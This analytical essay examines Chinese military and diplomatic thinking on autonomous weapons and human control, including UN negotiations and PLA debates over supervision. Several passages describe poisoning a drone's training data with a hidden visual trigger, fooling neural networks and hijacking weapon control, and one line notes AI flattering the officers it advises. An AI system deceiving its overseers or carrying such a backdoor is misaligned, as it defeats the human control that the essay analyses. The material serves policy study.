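A 2019 review by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun had already discussed this danger at greater length. Zhu was a research director at the National University of Defence Technology, and Long was a master's student there. They were reviewing *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons that they had helped translate into Chinese. Its author, the American analyst Paul Scharre, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. They present the book's central question as whether armies should cede life-and-death decisions to machines. Most of the review reports Scharre's arguments, so it is better evidence of what PLA academics thought worth passing on than of their own conclusions.

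Scharre calls the danger of excessive speed "flash war", after the "Flash Crash" that automated trading caused on the American stock market. Zhu and Long explain that it is most likely in computer networks, where events happen faster than in physical space. Systems there react to one another in microseconds, and the damage may be done before anyone notices.

This weakens Xu and Yang's example. An algorithm might find a missile silo in a second, but a missile from another continent needs about half an hour to reach it, which is long enough to ask a president or a chairman. Leaders would hurry because they feared that enemy missiles were already on the way. That fear has existed as long as the missiles have, but AI could make it worse by finding weapons that used to be safe in hiding. In missile defence and computer networks, though, people may be too slow. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast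 admitted that there are no good answers to how to control escalation, or end a war, at such speeds.

### Strange conditions and clashing systems

A weapon can also go wrong slowly. Xu and Yang wrote that AI must be highly adaptable because war is complex and changes quickly. A system trained to recognise tanks in summer photographs may miss a tank under snow, or mistake a snow-covered barn for one. Its operator may have no warning, because the system can give wrong identifications the same confidence scores as correct ones.

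Xu and Yang thought that the presence of other AI systems would make this worse. When several sides deploy AI on one battlefield, each system adds to the complexity that the others have to interpret. Their interpretations can conflict, which makes the systems more fragile and accidents more likely. The article gives no example, but one side's decoys might change the course of the other side's drones, and an automatic gun might classify the new course as an attack and open fire. Nobody will have tested the three systems together, because enemies don't share their software.

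Zhu and Long add a more general reason to expect accidents, citing Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are a normal feature of very complex systems. They also report Scharre's observation that users find a system harder to predict as it becomes more complex. An army that adds software to handle more situations may therefore understand its weapon less well.

### What an enemy can do

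Xu and Yang argued that reliability requires more than good design, because armies routinely break into and sabotage one another's systems. They singled out poisoned data, to which AI trained on large amounts of data remains vulnerable.

Suppose an enemy slips false examples into the pictures a drone learns from, so that it treats any vehicle with a certain painted stripe as harmless. The drone works normally until the stripe appears. Its operator can stop it at any time but sees no reason to, because nothing in it has broken. CISS quotes a standard under which control requires both a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct it. By that standard, a commander who misjudges what the drone is doing has lost control of it, even though he can still stop it.

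An enemy can also deceive a system trained on data that no one has tampered with. Zhu and Long note that deep neural networks, the technique behind most recent AI, are easy to fool in ways that defy common sense, so the deception is hard to foresee. Guarding the training data helps against poisoning, but it does not protect against a misleading pattern that the enemy paints on a roof the night before an attack.

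Takeover is simpler. An enemy who breaks into the control system can send the weapon elsewhere or turn it on its owners. The weapon is still controllable, but by the enemy. Zhu and Long observe that more autonomy means more software, which has more flaws for hackers to find. Human control also has a weak point, because an enemy can try to use any channel through which a commander can stop a weapon. Closing the channel protects the weapon from hijacking but also prevents the commander from recalling it.

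### A weapon that goes on learning

Xu and Yang's list omits learning after deployment. Many AI systems learn from data before they enter service and then stay the same until engineers update them. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, its behaviour may change slightly with every mission. By June, it may behave differently from when an officer approved it in March, and there may be no single day on which it broke a rule.

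Kania warns that an enemy could exploit such learning. For example, an enemy might repeatedly send harmless boats towards a coastal gun until it stopped treating boats of that type as a threat. In 2018, Chinese diplomats had listed learning beyond human expectations as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. Yet Kania, citing China Daily, notes that future missiles might learn continuously. Designers have reason to want this because enemies also change their methods.

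Some PLA authors worried about machines far more capable than these. In *A Review of the Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Field* (2024), Liao Wei, Wang Xiangyu and Li Hongwei judged that existing AI was still "weak", but wanted strict limits on any military use of "strong" AI to prevent harm to humanity.

### An illustration: drones that lose their link

Zhu and Long use "control" in two senses in their review. They report that a weapon "loses control" when jamming cuts its communications, and that more autonomy could solve the problem. Here, control means the weapon's ability to keep fighting. Elsewhere in the review, they write that full autonomy puts a weapon beyond human control because people can no longer stop it or the war.

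Eight drones are flying towards two radar stations on an enemy coast. A commander has approved both targets, and an operator can still call off the attack. Jamming cuts the link when the drones are ten minutes from the coast. They have enough fuel to circle for twenty minutes and still get home. Someone must have decided before the launch what they would do if they lost the link.

**If the drones return**, the enemy has defeated all eight with one jammer, and can do so every time once he works out the rule. The radars keep working, and the next aircraft to approach may have crews. No drone has attacked while its commander was unable to stop it, but if the commander still wanted the radars destroyed, the drones have not carried out his order.

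If the drones wait in case the link comes back, the decision stays with the commander for another twenty minutes, but the drones are easy targets and have lost any surprise. When their fuel runs low, they need another rule, either to return or to continue.

If the drones continue after the jamming cuts their link, they probably destroy the radars, and the jamming has achieved nothing. They have carried out the last order that reached them, but if the two governments agreed on a ceasefire five minutes after the link failed, they have also broken it. As a parallel, Zhu and Long retell the account in Scharre's book of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of the peace treaty had not reached them.

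While a drone's link to its commander works, obeying the last order is usually the same as doing what the commander wants now. Without the link the two can differ, and an engineer who is told only to make the drones obedient doesn't know which rule to write. A pilot who lost radio contact would face the same problem, but he could look at the situation and guess what his commander would want. The PLA's emergency rule lets an officer on the scene act first and settle matters with the Party committee afterwards, but a drone can't take that second step.

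The officers who launch the drones can instead set conditions. They might let the drones continue against a radar on an empty headland in open war, but make them return if the target is beside a crowded port or if they have received no signal for fifteen minutes. This is much as the committee sets a destroyer's limits and then lets it sail. The compromise is reasonable, but its weakness is that the enemy chooses when to start jamming.

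Chinese designers have described weapons with different degrees of autonomy. According to Kania, the designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone of the PLA Air Force, said it could land by itself if something unexpected happened. A senior designer at a state missile company told China Daily in 2016 that commanders could control future cruise missiles in real time, give them extra tasks in flight, or fire and forget them.

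Xu and Yang never mention the Party, though its emphasis on obedience might be expected to make it care about these risks. They argue from strategic stability and the risk of error, and an American strategist could have made most of the same arguments. Scharre also feared that states would enter an arms race because they were afraid of one another.

The subject was open to discussion, however. In November 2018 Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, published an article by Wang Zhaobing and Chang Sheng on shaping the "political attributes" of military AI. Kania cites the article when she suggests that China's leaders may hesitate to give machines control for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command".

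### Do the remedies fit the dangers?

Although their title was about managing risks, Xu and Yang proposed no remedies and only asked readers to pay close attention to the risks. Li Jiyong, writing about the future infantry on the same page of the newspaper, was more confident. He repeated the familiar formula that machines assist humans, and added that the human role undoubtedly becomes more prominent as technology advances. Xu and Yang evidently disagreed, since they expected advances in AI to displace human supervision.

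Human control has remained the standard official answer. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman was still calling for human primacy while criticising American use of military AI. Zhu and Long, following Scharre, are more specific about the human's role. They want armies to verify a system as well as trust it, and to keep a person who can intervene effectively when something goes wrong, like a circuit breaker. They cite the US Navy's submarine safety programme and its Aegis air defence system as military examples that come close to high reliability.

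A human operator acting as a circuit breaker can stop a drone that misreads unfamiliar terrain, provided that the operator is watching, the link works and the mistake takes more than a few seconds. People react too slowly to stop faster failures. An operator can catch errors caused by poisoned data only with another source of information, since someone whose screen labels a bus as a missile launcher will probably approve the attack. A 2026 warning raised the further risk that AI may flatter the officers it advises.

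Zhu and Long retell two accidents that show how difficult the job is. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence unit mistook an allied Tornado aircraft for a missile homing on radar and shot it down. Scharre blames too much trust in the machine. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Scharre blames this accident on too little trust in the ship's automation. The crew had the decision authority that PLA writers wanted humans to keep, so requiring a human decision would not have saved the airliner. People need to know when to trust the system, and training can teach this only for failures that somebody has foreseen.

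Testing should find some of those failures before the weapon enters service. According to Kania, the PLA had published no policy by 2020 on how it tests such weapons, although it had several bases for testing them. She considered the PLA fairly pragmatic about safety, but worried that it had no recent experience of war, which training and simulation could only partly replace.

In another article on Xu and Yang's page, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang gave a reason to agree with her. They wrote about computer war games, which require their designers to define every dimension of a problem in advance. They warned that even the average of many runs may be far from the outcome of a real war, because war contains randomness that no correction can remove. They recommended using simulation to find problems and understand how war works, but advised against relying on it for predictions.

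The same caution probably applies to testing AI weapons. Testers can find that a drone fails in snow, and may find that two of an army's own systems clash. They will miss a poisoned drone unless someone happens to show it the painted stripe, and their results go out of date as soon as a weapon learns something new. An army could forbid learning in the field and retest after every update, but its weapons would then adapt more slowly than the enemy.

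Law was another possible answer. The Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal issues of military AI in September 2019, and Legal Daily reported in its headline that many of these issues were "yet to be resolved", in Kania's translation. The PLA had no career path quite like that of American military lawyers, but some of its officers with legal training wanted lawyers in the chain of command to advise on operations.

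Like Hsieh, Zhu and Long are concerned about who answers for a weapon's mistakes. They conclude that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions for the laws of war to keep working, and compare giving machines full authority over those decisions to letting war slip the reins of the law. Law works best as a safeguard before launch, when a lawyer can object to a rule that lets drones continue towards a crowded port, and a commander who expects to answer for the result may be more careful. Neither can intervene once the link has failed, and a hacker who has taken over the drones is unlikely to follow legal advice.

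None of these measures deals with the prisoner's dilemma. A state that tests its weapons for an extra two years, or makes them wait for approval, still has to worry about a rival that does neither. Only an agreement would remove that worry, and Zhu and Long list four that Scharre considers: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a narrower ban on those that target people, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and a general principle preserving human judgment in war. They complain that he describes these options too briefly and object to what they see as American prejudice in his remarks about China and Russia, but they do not object to his case for keeping humans in control.

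An agreement between governments would not stop terrorists, and governments would find it hard to check one another's compliance because, as Kania notes, nobody can readily tell from a weapon's appearance how autonomous it is. The code of conduct is perhaps the most promising of the four, because rivals could agree on how a drone behaves when it loses its link without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. Governments had been arguing over that definition at the United Nations for years, and China's 2018 definition was narrow enough to leave out most of the weapons that armies were developing.

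## 2018 to 2025: What China told the United Nations an unacceptable weapon is

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike, with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Since 2016 they have been run by a group of government experts that decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

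In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). China's position paper of April 2018 dropped this proposal and instead described what a lethal autonomous weapon is. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or building them. On the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

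### The five features

China's list from 2018 reappears almost word for word in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough charge to kill, and the means to deliver it.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
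4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

In the 2022 paper, China suggested a treaty against weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so the treaty would not cover a weapon that lacks even one of them. The paper also describes the list as "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would make the ban narrower.

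The word "entire" also narrows the definition. Kania concluded that even limited human involvement would exclude a weapon. If the task begins with the launch, any weapon that a person launches has had some human involvement, so almost nothing would qualify. China probably meant the period after launch, but neither version makes this clear.

### A drone that picks its own target

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it. Suppose a crew sends one to a stretch of enemy coast without naming a target. Its software recognises air-defence radars, picks one and starts the attack. An operator can call the drone back at any point before it hits.

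The table checks this drone against China's list, and then checks a version that has no link to an operator.

| Feature | Drone that an operator can recall | Same drone without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries a warhead | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the operator can intervene throughout | Yes, if the task begins after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it looks only for radars | No |
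| Evolution | No, its software stays the same | No |

The recallable drone has one of the five features, although no human chose its target or approved the attack. Without the link it has three, which is still too few to count as unacceptable. Diving into a civilian airport's weather radar by mistake wouldn't add another, because the drone was still looking for particular targets.

China's suggested ban could also miss a much worse weapon, such as a drone that attacks every warm body it detects, soldier or child, and that nobody can stop. If the drone's software never changes, it lacks the fifth feature and the ban would not cover it. The laws of war already forbid such attacks, but the new treaty would add nothing against this drone. An old-fashioned landmine arguably has the first four features too.

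The fifth feature therefore accounts for much of the definition's narrowness, and it is also the hardest to test. People can tell that a weapon has learned more than they expected only after it has done so, and a manufacturer can always claim that it expected what the weapon learned. China seems to have recognized part of this problem, because it asked for more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

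The PLA's dictionary would count both versions of the radar-hunting drone as AI weapons. Kania noted that the diplomats' definition is much stricter than the dictionary's and warned that diplomacy and military practice may differ. Read literally, the two definitions hardly overlap, because an AI weapon in the dictionary distinguishes enemy targets, while the weapon China described in Geneva kills regardless of target. The PLA could therefore build nearly everything its dictionary describes without coming close to violating the ban.

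### What China would accept

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper on all military uses of AI to a CCW review conference. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported that Li called it China's first proposal on regulating such uses. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is mostly a list of things states should do, such as training operators, avoiding the premature use of dangerous technology and not seeking "absolute military advantage". It contains neither the five features nor a call for a ban.

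In the paper, China said weapons "must be under human control", but on stopping them it asked only that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". A state could therefore claim to have complied if it tried but failed to build a reliable way to stop its weapon. The paper also makes humans the "final subject of responsibility", but that doesn't require anyone to approve an attack.

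The 2022 working paper was firmer, proposing that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have the five features. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they are "always under human control" and people can suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

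Many weapons fit neither category. The drone without a link has only three of the features, too few to make it unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The drone that attacks every warm body also fits neither category. China proposed no rule for the weapons in between, although they probably need one most.

Under a strict reading of "at any time", a drone that an operator can normally recall would fail the test as soon as an enemy jammed its link. But China wanted states to decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation". A government could therefore decide that a rule programmed before launch, such as returning home after fifteen minutes without a signal, is enough control.

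Even a strict reading of China's definition requires only a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene, rather than one "in the loop", who must approve each attack. Kania noticed in 2018 that the Chinese military seemed fairly comfortable with having humans only on the loop.

### Reasons for a narrow ban

Some of China's reasons for keeping the definition narrow are good. In its 2022 paper, China pointed out that the technologies behind these weapons also have civilian uses. The more the talks try to cover, the more states will object, which makes an agreement less likely in a group that works by consensus.

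China also divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that autonomy in some of these steps does no harm. A reconnaissance drone can fly and search by itself without killing anyone. A general ban might therefore deprive states of legitimate defences and even peaceful technology. China wanted the experts to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people.

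All this justifies leaving out the reconnaissance drone, and perhaps the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but it does not justify requiring all five features at once. States could instead ban autonomous weapons that attack people and that nobody can stop. That ban would also be narrow, and it would still allow scouting and missile defence, but it would cover the drone that attacks every warm body. It would also use one of the distinctions China asked for.

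The blinding laser ban only partly supports China's argument. It shows that states can agree on a narrow prohibition, but as Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023) observe in a report for CISS, it covers only lasers meant to blind people permanently. Armies may still use high-energy lasers against satellites, for example. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons might be as easy to sign and still allow states to build most of them.

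### Does the definition protect China's own weapons?

Kania argued that banning weapons with the five features could be a symbolic act that implicitly legitimises all the others. China may also have wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the subject. In the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", law is a means of restricting and discrediting an opponent, and Kania doubted that China would accept real restrictions on itself.

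The facts show that the ban would have restricted China very little, but not that anyone drafted it for that reason. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected a ban outright by April 2018, and a government might understandably prefer to support a ban that has almost no effect.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, describe the same ambivalence. They find that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of which weapons it would cover, to exclude systems China expects to benefit from. But they attribute this to competition inside China, where people working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy have different practices. These practices produce different ideas of how much control humans should keep, and pull the official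 position in several directions.

If they are right, nobody had to design a loophole. A very narrow ban could satisfy a company that wants freedom to do research, an officer who wants better weapons, and a diplomat who wants China to lead the talks. The changes between 2016 and 2018, when China supported a treaty, left it out and brought it back within days, look more like the result of these separate interests than of a careful plan. Kania, however, read them as deliberate ambiguity, and the public record is not enough to show which reading is right.

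The CISS report by Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su helps to place China among the other states by describing two coalitions that disagree over "human control". The United States and allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia favour voluntary principles, while a group of thirteen developing countries wants a binding treaty. The report attributes the split partly to military technology, because states that can't build such weapons have more reason to want a ban. It draws on documents from the expert group, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and notes from six meetings the researchers observed.

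China is in neither coalition. It has called for a binding treaty, like the thirteen, but it is one of the strongest developers of military AI, and its definition of an unacceptable weapon would leave it nearly as free as the voluntary principles would leave the Americans. The three researchers do not draw this conclusion about China, but they warn that great powers may give machines more authority to open fire to keep their military advantage. They think any new protocol would probably fall short of strict human control.

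### Abstentions in New York

The General Assembly has also taken up the subject. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. On 2 December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). China abstained, the United States voted in favour and Russia voted against.

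A year later the vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained again, while the United States switched to voting against. China neither voted against nor abstained on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva.

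China may have abstained because it objected to the forum. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, reports in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that would include all states for the first time. Shortly before, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), China had called the CCW the most appropriate forum and said it wanted a binding treaty there "when conditions are ripe".

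This does not explain the second abstention very well. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly ordered no further talks of its own and urged the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It also noted the Secretary-General's appeal for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, the structure China had proposed in 2022.

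The remaining disagreement was probably about the order of work. In October 2025, China again supported a treaty once conditions were "mature", but wanted states to agree first on what the weapons are and how far the rules should reach (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). Wanting a definition before a treaty is reasonable. But the talks have lasted more than a decade in a body where one state can block any definition, so the same condition can also postpone a treaty indefinitely.

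### Whose control?

Later documents mention human control more often than they mention the five features. In April 2025 China sent the UN a document on military AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which recommends a "people-centered approach" and repeats that weapons must be under human control. The Chinese original, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses the phrase 由人控制, "controlled by people". Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* quotes the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, as wanting weapons to always remain under human control.

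On 27 November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. Jiang points out in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that it is China's first to include a chapter on emerging fields such as AI. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets it as a sign that Beijing wants to shape new security rules. In the English version from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China promises not to join an AI arms race, though it will go on modernising its forces. The part on military AI does not repeat the five features.

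Two phrases in that part are closer to PLA writing than anything in the earlier papers. One is that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in the outcome of a war. This is Mao's doctrine, which Ma Rongsheng had defended in PLA Daily in 2019. Mao and Ma presented it as a fact about war, but the word "should" makes it a requirement here, as if weapons might otherwise become decisive. The translation may exaggerate the difference.

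The other phrase, "to prevent unauthorized actions", gives a purpose for human control. In the 2022 paper, China had worried mainly about indiscriminate killing. A drone can destroy a lawful target and still act without authorisation, so this wording protects the commander's authority as well as civilians. In the PLA that authorisation ultimately comes from the Party, but the passage does not mention the Party, and every army wants to prevent unauthorised attacks.

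The 2021 and 2022 papers and the April 2025 submission do not mention Party command either. This is weak evidence, because China was proposing rules for all states, and a requirement to obey the Chinese Communist Party could not apply to other countries' armies. The content of the rules is more informative. Suppose a Chinese general launches a swarm of drones at Taiwan against orders. If he can recall them at any time, they attack only military targets, and he is prepared to answer for the result, the drones meet the 2022 paper's main conditions for an acceptable weapon, even though he has broken the PLA's most important rule, which is to obey the Party.

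Among the sources on China's diplomacy, Kania, an American analyst, is the one who discusses the Party. She doubted that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was still unreliable and partly because PLA command was centralised. She recalled that a company in China had taken a chatbot offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

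## 2021 to 2023: From approving each strike to supervising many

While China asked in Geneva that people be able to suspend weapons at any time, PLA officers at home were explaining why nobody would have time to approve each attack. They saw such approval as a temporary stage for machines that were still unreliable, and expected commanders eventually to supervise many weapons at once and step in when something went wrong.

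### From three days to ten minutes

Much of the argument was about speed. In a PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu estimated how long armies in five wars had taken to observe, orient themselves, decide and act.

| War | Time from observation to action |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
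| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Nearly real time |

They concluded that war was entering an age of instant kills, in which a commander relying on experience alone would look slow and dull.

The three officers gave no source for these figures and did not say whether each one describes a whole air campaign or an attack on a single target. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the human must be removed from the decision. The time fell from three days to ten minutes between 1991 and 2003, when AI had little to do with choosing targets. Most of that drop probably came from better sensors and faster communications, which cut the time needed to send a picture from a scout to a headquarters and on to an aircraft. The drones in the 2020 entry could both find a target and strike it, so the picture did not have to be sent to another unit. A human can approve an attack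 in nearly real time if he is already looking at the target.

The case for dropping approval of each strike is stronger when one person has to watch many weapons, and cheap drones make that likely. Writing in PLA Daily (2021) on 21 July, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million and that of an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, or roughly forty drones for one fighter. They considered unmanned warfare still fairly primitive but expected people in the combat loop to have much less to do as it matured. Iida had found a similar expectation in earlier PLA writing, that drones would do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front to decide strategy and direct campaigns.

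Yang and Gao did not expect this soon. They thought that crewed and uncrewed forces fighting together would remain the most effective combination for a long time. To show how dangerous intelligent weapons had become, they cited the killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 with a machine gun that used AI. Someone had chosen him as the target long before, so the killing is a poor example of a machine making the decision.

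On the same page, Dong Ming wrote about supplying troops and called for AI-assisted command with a human in the loop. A supply officer usually has time to check the computer's recommendations, but officers writing about combat doubted that a commander would have time. In a Huanqiu article, Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian argued that the human brain alone could hardly keep pace with modern war, and wanted AI to draw up plans and select the best of them.

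### The commander steps outside the loop

In PLA Daily on 17 March 2022, Yan Ke, Yang Kuo and Shi Tongbo described the change as a sequence of stages. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter on Chinese military and civilian AI, summarises their argument. They treat having a human in the loop as an intermediate stage, in which people and computers interact constantly and computers take over some of the work of command. As the technology improves, computers become more reliable and people trust them more. Commanders then give up direct control but can still change a weapon's direction, target or speed.

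CNA translates the article's title as "Human-on-the-Loop", which fits this description because the commander can still intervene. The Chinese words, 人在环外, literally mean "the human is outside the loop", which in English would normally describe a weapon nobody can influence after launch. A reader could therefore take the Chinese title to mean that the article proposes no human role at all. CNA's translation avoids that misreading but could obscure how far the article places the commander from the action.

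The argument is weakest on trust, because people may trust a machine not only when it is reliable but also when it has not yet failed in front of them or they are too busy to check it. The American crew that shot down an allied Tornado in 2003 trusted its Patriot system. Li Shihua and his co-authors had already warned in May 2021 that AI systems are full of "black boxes", with blind spots that people cannot predict and results that nobody can explain. They thought that greater autonomy would bring greater hidden risks, and that existing principles for governing AI were still unproven. Yan and his colleagues expected better technology to earn trust, but Li's group thought more autonomy would make that trust riskier. Both can be right, since a system may fail less often and still be harder to understand when it does.

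One way to justify trust in a system is to measure its reliability. In April 2022, according to CNA, other PLA Daily authors discussed how to evaluate intelligent command systems and wanted the tests to include actual command parameters. Such tests should give a commander better reasons for confidence than a demonstration would, though an enemy will still do things the tests don't cover.

Yan and his colleagues also wanted machines to present information through three-dimensional displays and virtual reality so that people could grasp it easily. Officers would give orders by voice or through a link to the brain instead of typing them. These changes would mostly reduce the time it takes to see a problem and issue a correction. Speaking to a drone would not help an officer work out any faster whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a bus.

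### What would stay with people

Twelve days later, on 29 March, PLA Daily printed an article by Xiao Xingfu of the PLA Naval Research Academy on the human role in unmanned operations. In CNA's summary, Xiao insisted that people would remain essential however autonomous the machines became, and gave them work at every stage:

- **Before a mission:** people plan it, decide when and how to use the weapons, and write algorithms that keep them within the laws of war.
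- **During it:** people monitor the weapons, redirect them when the battle changes, and can intervene.
- **Afterwards:** people judge how well the mission went and adjust the next one.

Xiao's article is compatible with Yan's, although it looks like a rebuttal. In both, a human watches and can intervene, and neither summary requires a human to approve each attack. The articles differ in emphasis and in how long their reasons will last. Xiao wanted people to redirect drones because the drones could not yet cope with rapid changes, a reason that weakens as the software improves. The need to keep weapons within the law does not weaken in this way, but Xiao would meet it largely through algorithms, so much of the human judgment would happen in an office months before the battle.

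Xiao also proposed incentives for operators of unmanned systems to stay in the PLA, and a common training programme with AI courses at specialised institutions. These proposals are more practical than most of the writing on human control. Training matters because supervisors are unlikely to know when to stop a system if they have never learned how it fails.

Political guidance in 2022 supported both more drones and the human role. In June, CNA noted one Chinese article reporting Xi Jinping's view that humans are the decisive factor, and another predicting that people and machines would organise themselves into fighting systems. At the Party congress that October, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper ran a series explaining the implications, including an article by Zhao and Su (2024), translated into English as *Dominating the Battlefield*.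 This guidance did not specify whether a drone needed permission to fire.

Zhao Xiangang of the National Defence University, who in 2019 had expected people and machines to become partners, came closer to an answer in a PLA Daily article of 20 April 2023, written with Lü Cong. They described a crewed aircraft or vehicle leading a group of unmanned ones. The commander has to operate his own machine, follow the battle, assign tasks to the others and correct their mistakes. Zhao and Lü warned that if he does all this by hand, the strain may throw the group into disorder and make the mission fail.

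Zhao and Lü wanted software to take over much of the rapid, repetitive work, leaving the commander to make high-level decisions and confirm "key events". They based this on a foreign army's system that lets one airborne commander manage several drones and alerts him when a mission reaches a critical decision. This is a compromise between approving everything and only watching. They did not say whether opening fire always counts as a key event. If it does, the human is still in the loop, but if only unusual attacks count, the drones carry out ordinary ones by themselves.

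They also recognized the limits of human attention. They distinguished three degrees of connection between a crewed unit and a drone: receiving its pictures, controlling the equipment it carries, and controlling its movements as well. More control was not always better, because an artillery unit that uses a drone to find targets needs the pictures, but flying the drone too would distract the unit from its guns.

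PLA Daily's writers were also forecasting an army they expected to have, and some of the pressure to give up approving each strike came from weapons that China had yet to build. Zhao and Lü described the unmanned systems of 2023 as having little intelligence or autonomy. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to set out the obstacles that the country's defence experts saw to developing and using military AI.

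### An illustration: twenty drones and one supervisor

If twenty drones search a battlefield and each reports one target a minute to an artillery unit, a single supervisor handling all the reports has three seconds for each decision. The time per decision is 60 seconds divided by the total number of targets reported per minute, so doubling either the number of drones or the rate at which each one reports halves it.

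Three seconds is only an average. If five drones report at once, the supervisor won't get to the last report for twelve seconds. Zhao and Lü's commander would have even less time, because he is also flying or driving.

If a proper check takes thirty seconds, the supervisor can examine only 20 of the 200 targets that arrive in ten minutes. If one report in twenty is wrong, the 200 include ten mistakes, and he will catch one on average if he picks his cases at random and judges them correctly. Whether the other 180 targets are attacked depends on whether his silence counts as approval.

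| Result after ten minutes | He must approve each attack | He can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Targets he didn't examine | No attack on any of the 180 | Attacks on all 180 |
| Correct targets attacked | 19 | 190 |
| Mistaken targets attacked | None | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why an army would be tempted to change the rule from approval to veto. It would make ten times as many correct strikes without more officers or better drones. It would also attack nine mistaken targets that no human had looked at. If the enemy is destroying the army's own guns in the meantime, a commander may consider the harm to people in those nine places acceptable.

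Ten supervisors could check every target properly, but the army would then need one person for every two drones and lose much of the advantage of autonomy. Software could instead forward only the doubtful cases, as Zhao and Lü's "key events" suggest. If it forwarded one target in ten, a single supervisor would have thirty seconds for each. But the software would have to detect its own mistakes, including those an enemy had caused.

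### What a veto leaves of command

A commander who can only veto strikes still commands in some respects. He, or someone above him, has chosen the mission, the area, the kinds of target and the time limit. He can also stop the whole group with one order, which is much easier than judging twenty targets a minute. If he notices that one drone has mistaken a bus for a launcher, he can halt all twenty before they repeat the error.

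Armies have never required a commander to approve every shot either. An infantry captain tells his soldiers where to fight and when they may fire, and they choose their own targets. But each soldier can see what he is aiming at and hold his fire. Nobody does that for the 180 targets that the supervisor did not examine. A veto system mostly removes the soldier's judgment, while the captain still gives orders and can call a halt.

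A veto is also more fragile than a power to approve, because a supervisor whose link is jammed cannot call off the attacks, and they continue unless someone has programmed the drones to break off. If each attack required approval, jamming the link would stop the attacks.

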